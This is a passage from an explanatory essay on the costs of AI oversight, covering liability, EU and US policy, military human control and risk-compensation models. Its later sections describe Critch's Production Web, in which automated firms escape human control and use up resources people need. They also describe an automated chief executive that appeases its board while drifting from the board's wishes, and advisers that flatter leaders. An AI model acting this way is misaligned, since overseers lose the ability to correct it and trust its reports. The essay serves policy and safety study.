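The standard of care matters too. Amodei wants AI companies to be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI regulation, but he doesn't think liability alone can ensure safety. Mowshowitz agreed on both points. If courts judge what is reasonable largely by what other developers do, a company can avoid damages by matching their oversight, even if it is poor. But courts don't have to accept an industry's habits. In 1932 an American court held tugboat owners liable for losing barges in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios, although most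 tugs at the time had none.

Insurance could turn the risk of a lawsuit into a yearly cost for a firm. An insurer might charge a company less if people review its AI's riskier decisions, as it does for a warehouse with sprinklers. If the discount were $50,000 and the reviews cost $40,000, the company would pay for them even if its managers didn't care about the people the reviews protected.

But an insurer needs to know how much the reviews reduce claims, and it has little experience from which to estimate this. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. An exclusion leaves a firm to bear its own losses, which gives it some reason to be careful, but doesn't help it work out which kinds of oversight are worth buying. A small firm that could never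 pay a large judgment may just accept the risk.

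## Whether states accept slower or costlier AI

A government, unlike a company, can make every AI developer in the country pay the alignment tax at once. It may also have more reason to, because it is responsible for people whom a company can ignore. In the earlier example of an AI financial adviser, oversight cost the company 10 per client and saved it 6, while skipping oversight cost outsiders 60. If 50 of that 60 fell on people in the company's own country, a government that counted their losses would find that oversight cost 10 and saved 56. It should then require oversight unless the rule cost the country more than 46 per client in other ways, such as business lost to foreign rivals.

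But no one can impose a rule on the government itself. In the 2017 essay that called for competitive alignment techniques, Christiano warned that a country that handicapped its AI industry out of caution might be overtaken by a less prudent one. A country's leaders might refuse an alignment tax that a company would accept, because a country that falls behind may lose a war rather than customers.

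How large an alignment tax a country can accept depends on its lead. Suppose two countries have equally good methods, and the work their AI does is proportional to their computing power. A country with k times as much computing power as its rival can then accept an overhead of up to k − 1 without falling behind. That is 900% if it has ten times as much, but only 20% if it has 1.2 times as much. If the two are level, neither can accept any overhead unless the other does too.

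### Why the great powers might pay

Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, argued in 2021 that the strongest states could bear a large alignment tax. He was responding to stories by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, in which automated companies compete so hard to produce more that they eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. Each company's board wishes the others would slow down, but they never reach a deal.

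Shulman thought governments would step in first. He put the annual output of the United States at more than $20 trillion, or more than $40 trillion with its NATO allies and Japan, and China's at more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. Only the world total seems to be adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries, so the figures probably understate these states' share. AI and computing were even more concentrated in these countries. These powers already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons.

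AI advisers aligned well enough not to lie would also warn leaders that a war, or a country where AI developers could do as they liked, might kill everyone, including the leaders themselves. At home, the advisers could help the government stop an AI company or its products from seizing power. Abroad, only a handful of powers would need to agree on a slowdown, and they could force it on everyone else. These powers could accept a large alignment tax and still stay ahead of smaller actors. Shulman expected them to be about as motivated as they are to avoid nuclear war, and more motivated than they are to limit climate change for the good of the world. He accepted that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could stop them.

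The argument is strongest when rivals are small. The United States could accept an enormous overhead and stay ahead of a country with a hundredth of its computing power, but it might need a deal with China before accepting even a moderate one. Shulman also assumes that leaders can trust their AI advisers. Amplified oversight is meant to make that possible, but a government that had saved money on oversight might have advisers that reported good news regardless of the facts. Leaders who would act on a warning that they themselves would die might also ignore a warning that their police statistics were becoming less trustworthy.

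Critch was less confident about the great powers. He put the chance of a race to the bottom between two or more cultures this century at 10% or higher. Each culture would gradually give up control over its technology, and over how safe that technology's economic activity is for people, until humanity died out. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3% at most. Both estimates had fallen over the previous three years because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments were pressing to regulate the industry.

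Shulman conceded that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking huge risks, even with aligned advisers, but he thought they probably wouldn't, which is compatible with a 10% chance. He and Critch disagreed more about what would help. Shulman thought reasonably good alignment would remove most of the danger, while Critch wanted more new researchers to work on how companies and countries could reach agreements. Neither derived his estimate from data.

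### Leaders who trust the wrong system

Another participant in the discussion described how a war could start even though the AI advisers are trying to help. Leaders hand military decisions to AI systems, wrongly believing the systems are extremely competent at making them. The systems recommend threats that take effect automatically if the other side crosses some line, and they sincerely assure the leaders that this is the safest strategy. Then someone crosses a line, and the fighting moves too fast for anyone to intervene.

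Shulman found it implausible that leaders would delegate completely and irreversibly to systems that were so bad at the job, since an AI powerful enough to run a nuclear arsenal should also be able to forecast the risk of a nuclear war. The participant replied that leaders might see a system do well in many other fields and assume it was just as good at running an arsenal. Competition could make them deploy it before testing that assumption. Even if they could take back control once a war had begun, they might not dare to, because a slower human commander could lose the war.

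A lower alignment tax would not be enough here, because the systems are already trying to do what their owners want. The missing safeguard is a test of whether they can manage a crisis competently. Such tests also take time, and a government in a hurry could skip them. They would be hard to design too, since no country can start nuclear crises just to test its AI adviser.

### Europe's delayed rules

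The European Union has made human oversight compulsory for some AI but has postponed the requirement. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, treats AI as high-risk when organisations use it for purposes such as hiring, education, migration control or access to essential services. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their decisions and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. The rules apply to both European and foreign companies that sell in the EU, so competitors face the same requirements in that market, but not outside it.

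In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, suggested delaying AI Act rules until technical standards and other tools were ready. The delay could last up to 16 months, according to eeNews Europe's *EU digital package promises €155B in savings*. Lawmakers replaced this flexible start with fixed dates, which the law firm Orrick lists in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
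|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain the human-oversight duties. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun.

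A stand-alone system on the market before December 2027 has to meet the requirements only if its developer substantially modifies it afterwards. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid them for years by making no substantial changes to it, which gives companies a reason to launch early. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

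EU lawmakers gave their reasons in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The technical standards were late, and so were the national arrangements for governing AI and checking that systems comply, which made compliance a heavier burden than expected. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes the same delays. They are a real difficulty, because a company that wants to comply needs to know what standard it must meet.

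Competition mattered too. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) presents the package as a way for companies to spend less time on compliance and more on innovation. Some of the changes are permanent. The new law narrows the definition of a safety component, so fewer systems count as high-risk. It also weakens companies' duty to make sure that staff know enough about the AI they use. Companies now only have to take measures to support their learning. Lawmakers pointed to the burden on smaller companies, but staff who don't understand a system are less likely to notice when it goes wrong.

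While loosening other rules, the EU kept its existing duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and gave its AI Office more power to enforce the Act. It also banned AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent, effective December 2026. Companies can't easily describe such a ban as a threat to European industry, and the victims can say exactly who harmed them and how, whereas victims of poor oversight in hiring may never learn why they didn't get the job.

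### What European oversight was expected to cost

The Commission's impact assessment for its 2021 AI Act proposal estimated costs for an average high-risk system priced at about €170,000. The percentages below show each cost as a share of that price.

| Cost | Estimate | Share of the system's price |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements, paid by the supplier | €6,000–7,000 | about 4% |
| Verifying that the system meets them, paid by the supplier | €3,000–7,500 | 2–4% |
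| Staff time for human oversight, paid by the user | €5,000–8,000 a year | 3–5% a year |

The oversight alone would cost €25,000 to €40,000 over five years, or 15–24% of the price, more than the other two costs combined. Cheaper training methods would do little to reduce this part of the tax, because it pays for people's time. The Commission made these estimates before companies began using AI agents for long tasks, and lawmakers have since found compliance harder than expected.

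The official estimates of savings from relaxing the rules are small. The Commission expected its digital package, which also covers data and cybersecurity, to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That excludes another €150 billion a year from European Business Wallets, a digital tool for companies to identify themselves and sign documents, because those savings wouldn't come from relaxing the AI Act. Even if the whole €5 billion came in one year, it would equal about 0.03% of the EU's annual output of roughly €18 trillion. eeNews Europe reports expected savings of €225 million a year for smaller companies from simpler documentation. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the estimates overly simplistic and one-sided, and warns that legal uncertainty and other harms could outweigh the savings.

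If Europe's caution is expensive, most of the expense must therefore lie outside these figures, perhaps in products that companies launch late in Europe or never launch there. Christiano had this kind of cost in mind, and it is much harder to measure than paperwork. European governments postponed rules that would have imposed a modest alignment tax, mainly because they weren't ready to enforce them. That is weaker evidence about whether they would accept a large tax.

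### The White House accord

The United States is home to most of the leading developers, so a binding American rule would cover much of the competition, but the government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

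The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with a White House task force led by the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
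- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

These steps cost very little compared with training a frontier model. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could hire one on 31 December and still have no findings a year later. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, so it could set low ones and meet them. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed. Gan expected no slowdown, because even developers that complied fully could move as fast as they liked.

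The accord could still help a government that later wanted to require oversight, because it would already have auditors at work and some standards to start from, which the EU lacked. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. That would matter more than the December deadlines, since it could turn a promise into a common rule.

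The American government has been reluctant to regulate AI even though the industry isn't united against regulation. The heads of leading companies have asked for limits that would also bind their rivals, so the government could impose some cost on developers with the support of several of them. Its reluctance seems to come more from foreign competition and a general dislike of regulation than from the cost of oversight itself.

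### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, two of Shulman's handful of powers, have at least begun to talk. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought such steps could keep problems from escalating.

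The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's risks and keep it always under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on minimum guardrails but gave no details of what these would require. Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches. In February, the American delegation to an AI summit in India had already announced its "rejection of global governance", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

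An incident channel costs almost nothing and doesn't slow anyone down, so agreeing to one shows little about whether either government would accept slower or costlier AI. But it could make restraint easier later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can keep to a safe pace only if each notices quickly when the other speeds up. A channel for reporting accidents would provide much less than that kind of monitoring, but officials who use it would at least get to know their counterparts.

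The American government has meanwhile tried to widen its lead over China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was probably many years behind in making such chips itself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, the United States has some of the room Shulman described and could give up part of its lead for oversight. But Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

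Export controls could make it easier or harder for states to accept a high alignment tax. Limiting a rival's computing power lets the leading country accept more overhead from oversight without losing its lead. But it may also make the rival less willing to agree to a common limit and more willing to cut corners to catch up. Which effect is larger depends on whether the leader uses the time it gains for oversight.

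### Britain's proposed compact

Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

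Disclosure and independent checks, which the Trump–Xi statements don't provide for, would help countries see whether others were paying for oversight. But the compact is only a proposal, and the United States, a G20 member, has already rejected global governance of AI. In Britain, Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a national AI law, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, although a parliamentary committee had called for such a law in September. A country with few frontier developers would lose little by legislating alone, but its law would have little effect abroad.

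### Human control of weapons

In military use, the main drawback of oversight is often delay. If an incoming missile is 30 seconds away and the defences need 20 seconds to aim and fire, an officer has at most 10 seconds to approve the shot. Extra computing power can't shorten the time the officer takes to decide.

Governments accepted less human control for the sake of speed long before modern AI. President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe advance authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded and they could not reach him, as the journalist Eric Schlosser has described. Eisenhower knew that someone lower in the chain of command might start a nuclear war by mistake, but he accepted this risk because waiting for his approval might have meant losing.

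American policy on autonomous weapons has a similar exception. A Pentagon directive, updated in January 2023, requires such weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before the military develops and fields them, though the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. The directive also exempts some supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time. These systems aim at objects such as missiles, so the exemption is easier to justify than one for attacks on people.

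China has called for human control too, but has defined the weapons it objects to very narrowly. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, it listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon, including that nobody could stop it once it had started and that it could learn to exceed human expectations. A drone that chose its own targets but had an off switch would lack the first of these two features. China could therefore support a ban on weapons that met the full definition and still build most of the autonomous weapons an army would want.

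In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, Bessent described a wider understanding. He told CNBC that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. He later said, more narrowly, that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI but no military agreement. Neither side has explained how the arrangement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

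Bessent said competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement. That may be true of the narrow version, because a president can approve an operation that takes weeks to prepare without delaying it. The wider version would cause far more delay, since one operation may involve thousands of decisions about what to strike. The US Secretary of War's demand for new models within 30 days of release also works against the wider version, because it leaves little time to learn when officers should distrust those models.

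The clearest evidence that speed can make human approval a formality comes from Israel. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military disputed this account and said its analysts examined each target independently.

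An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target can approve 180 an hour. With a ten-minute check the number falls to six, so an army would need 30 times as many officers to keep the same pace. An army that kept the 20-second check could still truthfully report that a human had been involved in every strike.

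## Whether a lower tax makes deployed AI safer

Developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it has a low alignment tax, as Tice and colleagues argued about their pretraining method. But a developer that adopts such a technique may also deploy more AI, or more powerful AI, because each use has become safer.

Suppose an AI financial adviser has a million clients and seriously misleads 2% of them each year. A new oversight method cuts the rate to 1%. Clients and regulators therefore trust the adviser more, so the company takes on more clients.

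| Clients after the improvement | Clients misled each year | Change in total harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million (no growth) | 10,000 | Down by half |
| 1.5 million | 15,000 | Down by a quarter |
| 2 million | 20,000 | None |
| 3 million | 30,000 | Up by half |

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safeguard has made each unit of activity safer. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies of other safety measures found little or no effect. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the EA Forum, cites especially strong evidence of risk compensation from NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. The effect must exist to some degree, since people would surely drive more carefully if their steering wheels had metal spikes pointing at their chests.

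### One developer without rivals

The essay includes a simple model of a single AI lab. People outside the lab do an amount of safety work S, and the lab then chooses how much capability C to deploy. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S). If the lab avoids one, its payoff is C + k, where k is the value of life without the AI. A catastrophe is worth 0. The lab therefore maximises

(C + k) · e^(−C/S),

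which gives C = S − k if S is larger than k. Otherwise it deploys nothing dangerous. The table shows the results when k is 1, first with no limit on useful capability and then with a limit of 1.

| Safety work (S) | Capability, no limit | Risk, no limit | Capability, limit of 1 | Risk, limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% | 1 | 22% |
| 10 | 9 | 59% | 1 | 10% |

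When S doubles from 2 to 4, each unit of capability becomes half as dangerous, but a lab with no limit deploys three times as much, so the risk rises. With the limit, the risk first rises and then falls as S grows. Aviation seems to have followed the second pattern. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once flying was common, further safety work greatly reduced the chance of a crash on each flight, because passengers had little to gain from faster and more reckless flying.

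When S rises from 2 to 4, the lab in the model rationally accepts less safety because it values the extra capability more. Its expected payoff rises from about 1.2 to 1.9. But if each unit of capability is worth only a tenth as much to outsiders, their expected payoff falls from 0.67 to 0.61. It would have been 1 if the lab had deployed nothing.

### Rivals who use up the gain

Competition gives developers another reason to trade safety for performance. In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) asked whether breakthroughs in AI safety always lead to safer AI. In their model, each company chooses a point on a curve that shows the highest performance available at each level of safety. The steepness of the curve measures the alignment tax, as the amount of safety a company loses when it raises performance.

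A company can use a breakthrough to become safer at the same performance, or to raise performance at the same level of risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that companies trying to beat their rivals may raise performance until they use up the whole safety gain.

The announcement doesn't give the formulas, but a related model by Jensen and colleagues shows how this can happen. Take their version in which only the winner can cause a disaster, and leave out the cost of computing. Two identical firms choose their performance, p₁ and p₂. The first firm wins with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂), and if it wins, its odds of avoiding a disaster are A·p₁^(−θ). Winning safely is worth 1, and a disaster costs each firm d. Each firm raises its performance until the better chance of winning no longer makes up for the extra danger. That happens when the risk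 of disaster is

1 / (2θ(1 + d)).

The risk does not depend on A, the firms' skill at safety. If θ and d are both 1, the risk is 25%. If a breakthrough doubles A, both firms double their performance, neither gains on the other, and the risk stays at 25%. If a breakthrough instead halves θ, so that extra performance reduces safety less, the risk doubles to 50%.

Modeling Cooperation considers such an increase highly unlikely in practice. It requires both an improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for who wins. The more general danger is that a modest breakthrough doesn't make deployed AI any safer.

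Firms can't fully offset the safety gain by raising performance if they reach a boundary beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. Suppose A is 3, so that each firm in the example would choose a performance of 1 without a boundary. If the boundary is at 1.5, doubling A lowers the risk from 25% to 20%, because the firms reach the boundary before they have offset the whole gain. If the boundary is at 0.5, the firms are already at it before A doubles, and the risk falls from 14% to 8%.

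A breakthrough may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, since they are already pushing performance as far as they can, whereas more cautious companies have room to take extra risk. The model assumes that the breakthrough doesn't change the limit on performance, but it might if safety researchers also discover how to build more capable AI.

Some safety work can still reduce risk when companies are below the boundary. For example, an insight might make today's systems safer but not carry over to more powerful ones, so a company gains little by moving to those. Improving only the leader's safety can also help, because it gives rivals no new reason to take risks.

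### States that had been waiting

A safety improvement can increase harm if it leads someone to deploy a technology they had been avoiding. In a preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied this using a model of two states racing for a military advantage. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Both states may learn more over time, and one that fully masters the technology can win without risking a disaster. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by e, which represents the enmity between them.

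In one of their examples, e is 0.3, one state starts ahead, and the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. The last column follows from the draft's other settings.

| Danger of the most powerful version, per deployment | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, but deploy the weaker version if the laggard catches up | 4% |
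| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits; both deploy the most powerful version if the laggard catches up | 9% |
| 15% | Both always deploy the most powerful version | 16% |
| 6% | Both always deploy the most powerful version | 6% |

Reducing the danger of the most powerful version from 22% to 15% roughly quadruples the chance of disaster. Further reductions make disaster less likely, because the states are already deploying that version whenever they can. But even at 6%, the race is more dangerous than when the risk deterred both states from deploying it. These figures assume that the states settle on the safest stable behaviour, so real rivals could do worse.

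A small improvement in safety is more likely to reduce the overall risk when rivals are bitter enemies, because they are already reckless. Friendlier rivals are more cautious, which makes the race safer, but an improvement has to be larger before it lowers that risk. Stafford and colleagues gave the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major powers had held back for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by accident. A partial advance in safety could persuade governments to field them while substantial dangers remained. Researchers might therefore do better to share their results only once they have greatly reduced the danger, or to work on a less powerful weapon that governments could use instead.

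### What was holding deployment back

If a developer would have deployed the same AI anyway, making it safer simply reduces the risk. One reader of *Notes on risk compensation* argued that this was true of AI because companies weren't showing "meaningful restraint". The essay's writer agreed that they weren't showing much at the time but thought there was a good chance this would change as AI became more powerful and dangerous. By late 2026, OpenAI had paused the training of its most capable models, and Anthropic had delayed its next training run and some launches. Better safety methods would probably shorten such delays, so risk compensation now seems a more realistic concern.

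The response also depends on who bears the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many harms from AI fall on third parties. A company that ignores a harm has no reason to expand deployment when that harm becomes rarer. If clients never discover that an AI adviser has misled them, halving its errors may simply halve the damage. Risk compensation is more likely for dangers that companies fear, such as lawsuits or losing control of a model.

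The response is larger when a small lead can decide the race. A NASCAR driver may win by going slightly faster, whereas an airline pilot would only save the passengers a few minutes. Gan calculated the effect in the model of three racing AI labs. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept the same pace, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs respond by raising the share of computing they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. For productivity improvements of 25% to 100%, the faster race cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk. These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions about the prize and the danger, but they show that even a fierce race need not cancel the whole reduction.

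Safety research can also make rivals more willing to slow down, whereas a safeguard that makes recklessness less dangerous can have the opposite effect. In an example by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms can keep to a safe pace if each expects the other to. If the danger of getting ahead of safety research is constant at 0.9, a safeguard that halves it to 0.45 takes it below the boundary of 0.5, so the safe pace is no longer stable and the firms race. But if safety research advances at 80% of the firms' maximum speed instead of 50%, racing is no longer stable at any danger above 0.4, including 0.45.

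Developers also respond differently when the tax on a safeguard falls. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness and chooses the safeguards that add the most safety within that limit. Suppose the limit is 10% and the tax on one safeguard falls from 6% to 2%. This developer can use the other 4% for more safeguards, while a developer aiming for a fixed level of safety would keep it as extra performance. The model works less well when the pressure for safety comes from regulators or the public, because the developer may then choose whatever satisfies them, even if another safeguard would reduce more risk for the same loss of usefulness.

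### Whether human feedback led to riskier releases

*Notes on risk compensation* suggests that RLHF may already have caused some risk compensation. Training on human feedback makes models more reliable, so companies may have felt comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. The essay gives no data to support this.

It is hard to test whether RLHF's effect on safety led companies to release models more widely, because RLHF also made the models much more useful. Companies would have wanted to release them widely even if RLHF had done nothing for safety. OpenAI was also selling access to the original GPT-3 before it introduced InstructGPT, so the lack of RLHF had not stopped it from releasing its most capable language model.

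A company that used RLHF before releasing a model may have already planned to release it. *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. Better evidence that RLHF leads to releases would be a case in which a company decided that a model was too dangerous to release, trained it on human feedback, and then changed its mind. Without such cases, that link is plausible but unproven.

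### Combining a low tax with a limit

*Notes on risk compensation* concludes that compensation is probably only partial in most cases, because safety measures usually seem to have some effect when researchers study them. People also take time to respond, and the risk is lower in the meantime. But the delay makes the long-run effect harder to measure, since a developer might respond to a safety paper years later.

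The extra deployment also has benefits. If the AI adviser in the opening example grew to three million clients, it would mislead 30,000 of them a year instead of 20,000, but it would serve 2.97 million properly instead of 980,000. Many people would accept that exchange, but it is much harder to justify when the danger is a catastrophe that would also kill people who never used the AI.

Misuse could also offset a safety gain, even if deployment stayed the same, because an AI that reliably does what its user wants is more useful to a terrorist too. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse by humans.

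A common rule can preserve the benefit of a low tax if it limits the total risk. A rule that only required every company to use the better method of oversight would still allow the adviser to triple its clients. If a regulator instead let each company mislead at most 15,000 clients a year, a company using the old method would have to shrink from a million clients to 750,000. With the new method, it could grow to 1.5 million and total harm would still fall by a quarter. The cheap new method makes the limit much easier for companies to accept, and the limit stops them from growing so much that they cancel out the safety gain. However, the regulator would need a way to count misled clients, which may itself require amplified oversight.

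A limit on capability is easier to check than a limit on harm. In the single-lab model, extra safety work eventually lowered the risk only when capability had a limit. Gan found a smaller benefit under a common rule that already kept development very slow, where the 25% improvement in safety research lowered the risk from 5.8% to 4.9% even though the best common pace became somewhat faster.

The rule also has to bind the right companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, suitable safety standards for both companies worked as a commitment, and the AI was safer and performed better than with no regulation or with rules for only one of them. A rule on AI financial advice might therefore have to cover both the bank that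 offers the advice and the developer of the underlying model.

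## Whether cheap oversight would end the pressure toward proxies

Suppose researchers made amplified oversight so cheap that a company could check everything its AI financial adviser did for almost nothing. The company might still use AI that pursues proxies, because the pressure to do so has three parts:

- Judging a real goal costs more than measuring a proxy. It takes an expert to tell whether a client got good advice, but anyone can read the balance of an account.
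- Checking takes time even when it costs no money, and a company that waits for approval may lose business to one that doesn't.
- Owners often ask for a proxy, such as a higher share price, and an AI that does exactly what they ask will pursue it.

Cheap oversight mainly reduces the cost of judging. Critch and Christiano argued at length about the other two parts in the 2021 discussion under Critch's stories of automated companies.

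### The Production Web

Critch (2021) called these companies the Production Web in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his story, technology firms sell software that studies a company's cash, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon let the software direct their staff. Companies that don't automate fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry. The most automated companies trade more and more with one another, and within a few years most of them have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

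Each company's goal is, loosely, to produce as much as possible. The companies supply people with so many cheap goods that they are hard to sue, because the main test in competition law is whether consumers are better off. They switch to digital currencies that leave auditors no useful trail. Even their boards can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they depend on the companies' facilities for basic needs and can't get past the facilities' defences. The companies no longer need human customers, and they gradually use up the resources that keep people alive.

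Critch told several versions of the story. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports on how the companies' spending will benefit society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and those countries' economies boom. Stricter countries loosen their rules too or fall behind. In the fastest version, automated organisations have deals with almost every major company within 150 days and win people over with free houses.

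All the versions end the same way, which was Critch's point. He described the competition to produce as a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues whichever people or machines carry out each step. His example was a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so it can be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to keep one person away. Similarly, shutting down one company's AI might achieve little if its rivals carried on. Critch wanted both AI systems with strong preferences against human extinction and a reduction in competitive pressure to a "tolerable level", though he admitted that researchers still had to work out what that level was.

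Christiano asked why companies would end up killing the people who owned them. He argued that a company with aligned AI would also automate fully, trade quickly and invest efficiently, but would use its wealth for whatever its shareholders wanted. He thought the story described companies whose AI was misaligned in the ordinary sense.

### Boards that stop checking

Critch replied with an example. An automated chief executive meets its board regularly, and the board's comments keep its decisions close to what the members want. The board then notices that these meetings slow the company down and tells the system to act without them. The system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop letting their systems act this way, but they never reach a deal. Critch pointed to antitrust law as one obstacle.

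Delay can matter even if the board works for free. Suppose the AI takes an hour to make each decision, the board takes 24 hours to review it, and the company can't start the next decision until the review is over.

| Checks | Average time per decision | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 hour | None |
| The board reviews 1% of decisions | 1.24 hours | 24% |
| The board reviews 10% of decisions | 3.4 hours | 240% |
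| The board reviews every decision | 25 hours | 2,400% |
| An AI overseer reviews every decision in one minute | 1 hour 1 minute | 1.7% |

An AI overseer would therefore remove nearly all the delay if the board could trust it without checking the decisions itself. The board could also review decisions afterwards, which wouldn't slow the company at all but would be too late for irreversible ones.

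Christiano disagreed that the automated chief executive was nearly aligned. He called a system that keeps its board happy from one meeting to the next, while drifting further from what the members really want, "a paradigm example of being misaligned". An aligned system would serve the board just as well between meetings and give back control when asked, so the board could cancel the check-ins without losing much. He thought the boards have to choose between speed and control only because their AI is poorly aligned, so progress on alignment would reduce what they have to give up.

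Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree. He pointed out that multiplying 1 by itself a million times gives 1, but doing the same with 0.9999 gives practically zero. A system might be aligned well enough to satisfy its board and still sacrifice a little of what people value in each of many decisions.

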